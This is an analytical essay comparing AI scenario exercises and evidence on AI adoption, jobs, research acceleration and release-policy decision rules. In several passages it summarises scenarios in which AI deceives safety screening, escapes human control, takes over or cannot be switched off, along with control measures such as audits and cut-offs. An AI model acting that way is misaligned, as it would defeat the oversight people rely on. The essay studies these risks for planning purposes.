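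*AI as Normal Technology* has no dated events. It is partly a prediction of the median outcome and partly advice on how to treat AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that when the *AI 2027* team asks Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They think scenario forecasting makes sense only to people who expect a sudden transformation. That is hard to accept, because the British government's Slow Burn and Augmented Growth scenarios describe gradual change in detail, and a planner needs something like them to stress-test a policy.

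### From the laboratory to the office

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new idea to its effects into four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Then individuals and firms adopt the products, and finally the technology diffuses through society, which can require new laws and new ways of organising companies. A laboratory can announce a new method in a day, but the later steps can happen only so fast.

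One limit is reliability. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied better data. That took over two decades because a crash can kill somebody. Medicine also adopts AI slowly, for good reasons. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

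Organisations also limit how quickly a new technology becomes useful. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Similarly, an AI system that could order stock perfectly would be of little use to the café couple until their till recorded what they threw away and the bakery accepted electronic orders, and a more capable model wouldn't speed up either change.

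Regulation and liability slow adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor think both also reward careful companies. The self-driving car company Cruise, for example, was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. They give social media as a counterexample. People know whom to blame when a car crashes, but researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to society, so neither customers nor regulators put much pressure on social media companies.

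The normal technology view allows AI capabilities to advance rapidly and predicts only that the effects will be gradual, so the quality of a new model is weak evidence for or against it. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some warmed to the view, but the guide said they had probably misunderstood it. Testing the view requires looking at what people do with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

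### Work, control and risk

As machines took over manual work, factory jobs shifted towards operating and monitoring the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change office work in the same way, so that a growing share of jobs consists of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They have in mind audits, alarms that alert a person when something looks wrong, automatic cut-offs, and limits on each system's access to what its task requires. A person wouldn't approve every decision, because that would waste most of the benefit and lead to approvals without real scrutiny. They expect companies to pay for most of these controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

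This prediction is the reverse of the worry about Tool AI, that agents working alone would undercut people with tools. Both can be right at different times. As in the bookkeeping example, the market favours human control only while AI is unreliable, so the prediction holds only if reliability improves slowly or new tasks still need people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. They compare AI with people who use AI, because people have always extended their abilities with tools, and they think there are few real tasks in which these people would fall far behind AI working alone. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions are valuable as tests because they concern ability, so slow adoption wouldn't excuse their failure.

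"AI as Normal Technology" calls a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The paper argues that poor behavior in minor tasks would keep a system from being used for more important ones, as with a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly. An AI system that only pretended to behave well would pass this kind of screening, but the paper treats deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it.

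The essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. This is a large omission for planners, because the stand-offs and wars in the CFG and CIGI scenarios come from governments that accept risks no hospital or airline would. A military that fears losing may deploy AI before it is as reliable as civilian buyers require.

### Preparing for shocks

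Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of letting only a few closely watched organisations build powerful AI. The policy makes sense if superintelligence is coming, but they think the knowledge has already spread too widely, and that relying on a few models would give everyone the same weaknesses and a few companies too much power. They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Against phishing, for example, they would improve email filters and browser warnings, since a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud.

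Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help in any future, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press. CIGI's no-regrets measures overlap with these. The disagreement is about measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but do harm if it isn't, above all the release of open models. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously while preparing to change course. That works for a decision to have several regulators instead of one, which a government can reverse, but not for the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

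"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects probability estimates as a way to settle the matter, since there is no record of similar events to base them on and experts' guesses differ enormously. But a government has to decide how much to spend on each danger, and any budget implies a rough judgement of how likely each one is.

Slow adoption would delay the benefits of AI too, so "AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies to encourage adoption as well as resilience. It calls on governments to train workers, publish data, improve the electricity grid and clear up legal doubts, as an American law did in 2000 when it made electronic signatures valid and helped online commerce grow. It also proposes taxing AI companies to support the arts and journalism, and strengthening the safety net for people who lose their jobs.

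### A publisher's two futures

O'Reilly, a technology publisher and training company, used the normal technology view as one of two futures in a scenario exercise for businesses. The other is an "economic singularity", in which AI does most cognitive work within this decade and the owners of capital take a much larger share of income. The aim is to find "robust strategies" that would succeed in both. To tell which future is arriving, readers watch for "news from the future", present-day events that could be the start of either one.

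| Driver | Signs of an economic singularity | Signs of a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Market structure | One winner gains advantages that compound | Customers switch easily between several suppliers |
| Capability | A leap that surprises insiders, or a breakthrough in robotics | AI still needs human checks, and success in coding doesn't carry over to medicine or law |
| Money | Job losses across many industries, and data centres that stay busy for years | Ordinary firms report measurable returns after a bubble bursts |

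O'Reilly then asks ten "what if" questions and answers each with advice. A firm should sell something that customers would pay for at full cost, in case investors stop subsidising AI. It should run as much as it can on small models and its own machines, in case electricity runs short. It should restrict what each AI agent can reach and keep a person in charge of large payments, in case a worm tricks agents into paying false invoices. A firm that uses AI to help its staff do new things is also safer from a political backlash than one that uses it to fire half of them.

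This is good advice, and most of it would hold without any scenarios. The signals are less reliable. O'Reilly counts a leap in capability as evidence for the singularity, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even after such leaps, so that signal can't distinguish the two views. O'Reilly also took the prospect of Anthropic going public before OpenAI as a strong sign of normality, but a company that expected a singularity would want the money just as much. The reports O'Reilly recommends from people who use AI at work are better evidence, especially on how much checking the systems need and whether that amount is falling.

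Neither future includes a loss of control or a war. A software firm can reasonably ignore those possibilities because it couldn't do much about them, but a government that used the exercise would have to add them.

### The exchange with the authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* within two weeks of the normal technology essay, and replied to the essay in detail in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one survey 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. In the *AI 2027* story, the users who matter are AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology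 better than anyone, and can use a new model on the day they finish it.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project also disputes the speed limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and that could improve. On control, the AI Futures Project compares ordinary security measures to a good password, which stops common criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. A superintelligence would be more like the agency. It also argues that uncertainty about a danger is a poor reason to act as if the danger did not exist, and compares the dismissal of speculative risks to early 2020, when some people thought a Covid pandemic too uncertain to prepare for.

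In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that "deployment is not diffusion". Millions of people can get a new feature on the day it is released and hardly use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 12% and the 76% measure different things, and neither shows how often the AI changed what a doctor did. The guide responds less fully to the point about AI companies, which can use AI for their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

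In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in publishing a list of 11 points of agreement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The most important points concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until then, and that it will stop being one if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They also agree that:

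- AI could soon match experts on most existing tests and still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight
- nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned
- AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons
- developers should have to disclose their safety measures and admit independent auditors
- a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it

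Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with the three *AI 2027* authors about whether strong AGI is near. The three gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 at the time, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They don't think a company can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn from the real world at its pace. *AI 2027* expects automated AI research to get around that obstacle, and it expects other forms of control to fail against unaligned superhuman systems.

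Before they wrote the list, Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, but found none. Planners can therefore choose policies for the next few years that satisfy both sides. But both sides also predicted a few years of ordinary-looking progress, so such progress can't show who is right. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that gradual early effects don't prove that a technology is normal.

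### More code, not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers took up AI sooner than people in most other professions and their work leaves records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers with the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions.

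The explanation is that people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues measure how well AI's output can stand in for this human effort, and get an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of their model shows what that means. Give code and human review equal weight, and set both at 1 to begin with:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

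The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the code and review stays the same, output rises by about 21%. If AI produces an unlimited amount of code, output rises by only 26%, because the reviewers can't keep up.

This is very close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The study also found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces it covered, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them, which is also very close to their prediction. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

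But the calculation assumes that humans continue to do the reviewing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company where that assumption did not hold. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their output of pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month, going from about 21 a month each to 44. AI caused only part of that rise, and the researchers' main estimate is that it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

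Some details fit slow adoption. The order had little immediate effect, and the gains grew as each developer used AI more. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer parts of the code but only 12% in parts from before 2022. The firm was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for other companies.

The firm's review practices fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view much less well. Humans reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the need for reliability to keep people in control, but the firm handed over much of the checking in less than a year. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the decision may have been sensible. However, developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. A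 firm that makes customer-support software can also tolerate mistakes that a hospital can't.

Neither study covers the AI companies, where the AI Futures Project expects the decisive change. Slow gains in old code at a software firm are weak evidence about a laboratory that writes its own tools. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, so the speed-up in AI research that Croxton reported should worry them more than either study.

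### The jobs that nobody offered

The evidence on employment is harder to interpret. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, mostly because employers didn't hire people, and names AI as a possible cause. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reported that RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

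The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend used. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, extended the 1.9% annual growth of 2015–2019 and found about twice as many jobs missing. The fall in employment is a firmer finding than either estimate, since it doesn't require guessing what would otherwise have happened.

Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak of employment in the main white-collar industries to November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Employers could not have reorganised around ChatGPT by then, so something else must have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it. The same industries went on producing more with fewer people, which could mean that AI was helping or that firms had previously hired too many people.

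Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. But in the year to May 2025, employment in 18 occupations that the American government considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2% while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health-care industry, the fall was 1.6%.

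If AI caused only a small part of the shortfall, the figures fit the normal technology view, which expects heavy losses in particular occupations. If AI caused most of the shortfall, it changed a large part of the labour market within about three years, much faster than electricity changed factories. The available data aren't enough to tell which is true. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, explains that American surveys often record only whether firms use AI, and don't link the answers to what happens to their workers.

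A government could fix that fairly cheaply by asking how many hours employees spend using AI and linking the replies to hiring records. It should review its retraining schemes without waiting for the results, because programmes for people who have lost their jobs don't help graduates who were never hired.

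## Which drivers separate catastrophic from beneficial outcomes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a mixed outcome largely because they assume adoption is slow. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a more extreme one because AI companies can use their own models without waiting for anyone else. The other cases depend on similar assumptions, and the table compares seven of them. Of the two threat exercises, it includes only CIGI's, because Kilian and colleagues' 46 conditions don't fit the columns.

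| Case | Speed of progress | Control over AI | Who holds power | Access to models | International rivalry | Adoption | Does policy act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Plateau to take-off | Fails completely in one ending | One developer to many | Varies, but no strong open models without misuse | Treaty to war | Follows capability | In some endings |
| Britain, 2026 set | Slows, continues or takes off | Good in three scenarios, poor in two | Two companies to many countries | Mostly closed to open | Shared standards to arms race | Mostly rises with capability | British policy off |
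| CIGI | Stall to superintelligence | Reliable to none | One developer to many | Not a separate driver | Strong, possibly war | Risky if too slow or too fast | Recommended afterwards |
| *AI 2027* | Very fast | Lost in one ending, regained in the other | One company, then AI or a committee | Leading models closed | Race with China | Fast in government and AI companies | Late, by one vote |
| *AI 2040* | Slowed by treaty | Good enough by 2040 | Dozens of companies | Public research, no new advanced open models | Verified deal | Very high | On, and wise in the US |
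| *AI Pathways* | No race to superintelligence | Kept by design | Spread in d/acc, unsettled in Tool AI | Wide for protective tools | Cooperation needed but not explained | Wide | On, especially for Tool AI |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Fast methods, slow effects | Ordinary controls work | Fairly widely spread | Open, with caution | Military AI left out | Takes decades | Modest action |

Most drivers can help or harm, depending on the other conditions in the scenario, and no single driver separates the beneficial outcomes from the catastrophic ones.

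### Fast progress raises the stakes

CFG's Take-off scenario ends either with material abundance or with 220 million people living in zones they are not allowed to leave. The two endings of *AI 2027* are similarly far apart. Scenarios with slower AI progress have a narrower range of outcomes, because their AI can neither end scarcity nor overpower humanity.

According to its notes, the Centre for Future Generations assumed that the largest training runs initially grow 3.25-fold a year in both Diplomacy and Arms race, and that AI research becomes automated equally fast in both until 2027. One scenario can still end in "Licensed utopia" and the other in "Hot war", because governments respond differently.

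Faster AI progress raises the odds of catastrophe because it leaves people less time to notice and fix problems. The researchers in *AI 2027* have about three months to solve alignment. For *AI 2040*, Lifland estimates a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover if the dangerous period lasts about a year and 72% if it lasts about six years, although the plans he compared also differ in other ways. Slow progress can still be dangerous. In Britain's Open Frontier scenario, AI has the lowest possible capability score, yet operators lose control of some systems.

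### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

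The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

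Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Whether it is ahead depends on which estimate he uses. The "progress multiplier" in *AI 2027* covers only progress on algorithms, while METR's figure covers progress from all sources. The two can be compared by assuming that algorithms supplied half of the old pace and that AI speeds up only that half. At 1.9 times the old pace, with AI causing 80% of the increase, algorithms would now supply 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.22 times the old overall pace, about 2.4 times as much as before. The multiplier in *AI 2027* is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so 2.4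 in October looks slightly early. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives a multiplier of only about 1.6, close to the scenario's value for early 2026.

The scenarios depend most on whether the acceleration of AI research is self-reinforcing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes a naive extrapolation in which it is, and which leads to superintelligence within a year. The pace of research took about a year to double. In a simple version of the arithmetic, each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the next ones take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and all of them together take one year.

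The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's acceleration came about a year later and looks much the same, so it may be a late, one-off gain from the same kind of training. Progress would then continue at the new pace rather than keep accelerating. The lower figure for all developers fits this explanation fairly well, since a company that is catching up accelerates more than the field as a whole. But METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist didn't have.

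### What OpenAI's data add

The second piece of evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure is "loss", or log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures, although publishing them helps competitors see where the company stands. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models on text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

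This doesn't mean that AI is getting more capable seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't measure. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR has also noticed a gap between the two kinds of measure. OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend, while two indexes of capability don't. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

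The sudden drop could also have happened without AI speeding up research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. In that case, the rate since February would be weak evidence of the rate in 2027.

### Which plateaus are still possible

This evidence counts most against CFG's Plateau scenario, in which progress levels off by late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving. But the same figures suggest that pretraining had already been through something like a plateau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart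 from the larger GPT-4.5. The models still became much more capable because other kinds of training improved, so planners can't infer a general slowdown from trouble with one method.

CIGI's AI Stall scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026, would now require progress to stop abruptly. Britain's Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios are more plausible. Their slowdowns begin after 2028, and the causes, such as a chip shortage or a conflict that disrupts supplies, could stop a fast trend as well as a slow one.

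The evidence on pace doesn't favour either a good or a bad ending among the fast scenarios. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed tying the pace of AI development to how well companies can control it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's suggestion that each company commit not to pass certain levels of loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but pointed out drawbacks, including that companies under such a limit would have a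 reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

### Control is necessary but not sufficient

Every case that ends well has some way of making AI behave acceptably. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers solve alignment; in Tool AI, developers limit what the systems can do; and in *AI as Normal Technology*, audits and automatic cut-offs are enough. The endings in which AI kills or subjugates people all lack this.

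However, in some of the good endings, AI systems behave acceptably without being under human control. In CFG's "The cognitive revolution", people have lost much of their influence, and life is good because the systems mostly continue to serve human welfare. *AI 2040* ends with AI systems that nobody can switch off, after years of work to make them trustworthy. A good ending therefore needs either AI that people can correct or AI that doesn't need correcting, and only the first option leaves room for mistakes.

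Controlling AI systems isn't enough to ensure a beneficial outcome, because the outcome also depends on what people decide to do with them. In Britain's Transformation Economy scenario, AI scores 4 out of 5 for security, but unemployment still reaches the level of a recession. The systems do what their operators want, and many operators want to employ fewer people. In CIGI's Hyperpower scenario, perfect control over a superintelligence could make one faction's rule permanent.

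### Concentrated power can help and then harm

The Centre for Future Generations treats having a clear front-runner as a driver, partly because a developer with a large lead has more time to work on alignment and governments can intervene more easily. The AI Futures Project instead wants dozens of companies at the frontier, so that none has a large lead.

Timing helps reconcile these positions. A lead over rivals is useful while a system is dangerous, because the leader has time to stop and fix it. Once the system is fixed, the same lead gives the leader power over everyone else. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead gives researchers time to solve alignment, and then leaves a small committee in charge of the world.

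A government that concentrates AI development for safety should therefore decide beforehand who will take the power back and how. *AI 2040* avoids the problem by spreading the technology first.

### Access depends on what spreads and who can use it

Wide access keeps power spread out in d/acc and Plan A, while in Open Frontier it gives criminals and hostile states better weapons. The outcomes differ partly because "access" means something different in each. Buterin wants protective tools such as air testers to spread. Plan A spreads research, and with it the ability to compete, but keeps advanced models in data centres that governments can inspect. In Open Frontier, the models themselves spread, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

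A scenario's outcome also depends on whether it assumes that attackers or defenders gain more from a model. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* explains that open-weight models encourage innovation and prevent the concentration of power, but require strong defences against misuse. Wider access makes the world safer as well as more equal if defenders gain more, but more dangerous if attackers do.

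The two slow scenarios from Britain's GO-Science make different assumptions about whether defences keep pace with attacks. In both, AI is equally capable and the gap between open and closed models narrows. In Slow Burn, defences generally keep pace, partly because AI finds and fixes weaknesses in software, and security scores 4. In Open Frontier, attackers generally stay ahead, and security scores 2. Open models allow more thorough outside evaluation in Open Frontier, but people can also retrain them for attacks that last weeks.

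The balance may also differ between fields. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but a city can't install air filters in every building that quickly when an outbreak begins. A government might therefore reasonably welcome open models that are good at finding software flaws while restricting ones that could help someone design a biological virus.

### Rivalry and adoption work through other drivers

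Much of the harm from rivalry comes from pressure to use AI before people can control it, as in Britain's Take-Off. A world without rivals can also be unsafe, as it is in Hyperpower.

Rivals in these scenarios usually show restraint because they can check what the other side is doing. In CFG's *Arms race*, the United States refuses a pause because it can't verify one. The two governments in *AI 2040* trust each other no more than the rivals in *Arms race* do, but inspectors and monitoring devices allow them to slow down together. Verification technology is therefore one of the better investments for a government that can't improve relations between Washington and Beijing.

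The cases differ most on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as the main factor slowing AI's effects. The Centre for Future Generations considered using a billion weekly users as a driver but dropped it, because it thought adoption depended largely on capability, competition and alignment.

How widely AI is adopted may matter less than where it is used. Transformation Economy scores 5 for adoption and Take-Off scores 4, but Take-Off is far more dangerous because its AI runs critical systems. A country with few AI users could still face a catastrophe if those users included its armed forces.

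### Part of the difference comes from the rules

Britain's scenarios leave out new action by the British government, while *AI 2040* recommends a policy and assumes that the American government adopts it and makes good decisions. With such different assumptions, similar endings would be surprising.

These different rules also make it hard to compare drivers across cases. Progress is slow in *AI 2040* because governments slowed it, and in Slow Burn because developers ran out of computing power and ideas. Both would count as "slow" in a table, but only the world of *AI 2040* has inspectors, shared research and an agreement to use the extra time for safety.

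A better test changes the policy but keeps the author and the assumptions about technology the same. Lifland did this when he estimated a 42% chance of a great future under Plan A and a 10% chance in an all-out race. His figures are guesses, but the difference between them at least comes from the plans rather than from two institutions' instructions to their writers.

Even within one exercise, scenarios usually differ in more than one driver. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but differ in distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement and cooperation. Augmented Growth turns out better, but a minister can't tell from the scenarios whether that is because of the international standards, the larger number of companies or the employers who kept their staff.

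### The society that AI arrives in

All these drivers describe AI or the people who build, use and regulate it. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* that the surrounding society matters just as much, using the atomic bomb as an example.

Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. It used two against Japan at the end of the Second World War, and an arms race between two blocs followed. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if physics had advanced soon enough for countries to build bombs in the early 1930s. The Great Depression had left millions desperate, dictators were gaining power, and the League of Nations couldn't stop aggression. Germany or Japan might have used the bomb for conquest, or fear of it might have prevented the Second World War. They don't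 claim to know which, but the century would have gone differently even though the weapon was the same.

One objection is that nobody can check a history that didn't happen. Virmajoki and Laakkonen accept that some of these histories are far-fetched, but think careful ones are still useful. A more serious difficulty is that society also influenced *when* the bomb arrived. The American government paid for it because of the war, and a government during the Depression might have refused. Virmajoki and Laakkonen acknowledge that war sped up the work, and suggest that international competition could do the same for AI. Planners therefore need to discard some combinations of technology and society, as in morphological analysis.

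They propose a "dual approach" in which planners write one set of scenarios about AI and another about the context, which can be the whole world or a single organisation. Planners then "inject" the AI scenarios into the contexts. Three AI scenarios and four contexts would produce up to 12 combinations.

None of the seven cases fully separates the effects of social conditions from those of technology. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) came close to including two social conditions, a global recession and a public backlash against AI, but removed both from its final list of drivers because they act mainly by changing other things. Virmajoki and Laakkonen suggest asking what would happen if a major AI breakthrough came during an economic crisis, but CFG's final drivers don't allow a direct test of that question. *AI 2027* changes two votes on one committee, and *AI 2040* changes one president's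 decision. *AI as Normal Technology* gives society the largest role, but it describes only one society. The two futures in *AI Pathways* differ in both social arrangements and technology, so readers can't separate the effects.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy come closest to isolating the effect of how employers and governments respond, because the AI in the two scenarios is nearly identical. But both begin in Britain in 2026, with the same wealth, institutions and dependence on foreign companies, so comparing them doesn't show how those conditions affect the outcome. If the AI in Transformation Economy arrived instead in a country whose public investment fund owned a large share of the two dominant American companies, many people would still lose their jobs. But part of the profit would come back to them, and shops would keep more of their customers.

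## How planners choose what to aim for and what to avoid

The same driver can help in one scenario and harm in another, so a government has to compare policies across several futures without knowing which one is coming. After the stress-testing that the British government recommends, somebody still has to weigh a good result in one future against a bad result in another, and the usual rules for doing so can give opposite answers.

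### Three policies and three futures

Suppose a government has to decide how companies may release a new generation of AI systems. Under rapid release, anyone can buy the systems as soon as developers finish them. Under staged release, a few hundred organisations get them first, and access widens only after each group has used them safely. Under a halt, nobody gets them. The table gives invented scores for how the country would fare, where 0 means no change from today.

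| Policy | Catastrophic future | Mixed future | Beneficial future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid release | −100 | 20 | 60 |
| Staged release | −30 | 25 | 45 |
| Halt | −10 | 0 | 5 |

In the catastrophic future, the systems are dangerous and hard to control, and rapid release spreads them everywhere before anybody notices the danger. A halt still loses 10 points there because other countries release similar systems. In the beneficial future, a halt gains 5 points because the country can buy medicines that others develop.

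A cautious minister might compare the worst result of each policy and pick the least bad. The worst results are −100, −30 and −10, so this minister halts. Decision theorists call this rule maximin because it maximises the minimum. It ignores everything else in the table, so the minister would still halt if rapid release were worth 6,000 points in the beneficial future instead of 60 and the catastrophic future had a one-in-a-million chance. The title of RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* suggests this rule, but the article more mildly advises leaders to be ready to adapt their plans.

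Another minister might ask which decision would look worst in hindsight. A policy's "regret" in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score available there. In the beneficial future, staged release scores 45 and rapid release scores 60, so staged release has a regret of 15.

| Policy | Regret if catastrophic | Regret if mixed | Regret if beneficial | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
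| Rapid release | 90 | 5 | 0 | 90 |
| Staged release | 20 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Halt | 0 | 25 | 55 | 55 |

Staged release has the smallest maximum regret. Under this rule, missed benefits count as much as losses, but the choice depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose an adviser adds a publicly funded crash programme that scores −150, 10 and 140. Its maximum regret is 140, so the minister wouldn't choose it. But it raises the best score in the beneficial future to 140, which raises the maximum regret of staged release to 95, while that of rapid release stays at 90. The minister would therefore switch from staged to rapid release.

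### What changes with a probability

To use probabilities, the minister multiplies each score by the chance of that future and adds up the results, which gives the expected value. Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophic future, and split the rest equally between the mixed and beneficial ones. If there is no catastrophe, rapid release then averages 40 points, staged release 35 and a halt 2.5:

- rapid release: 40(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 40 − 140*p*
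- staged release: 35(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 35 − 65*p*
- halt: 2.5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2.5 − 12.5*p*

Rapid release has the highest expected value if *p* is below 1/15, or about 7%. Staged release is best from there up to 13/21, or about 62%, and a halt is best above that.

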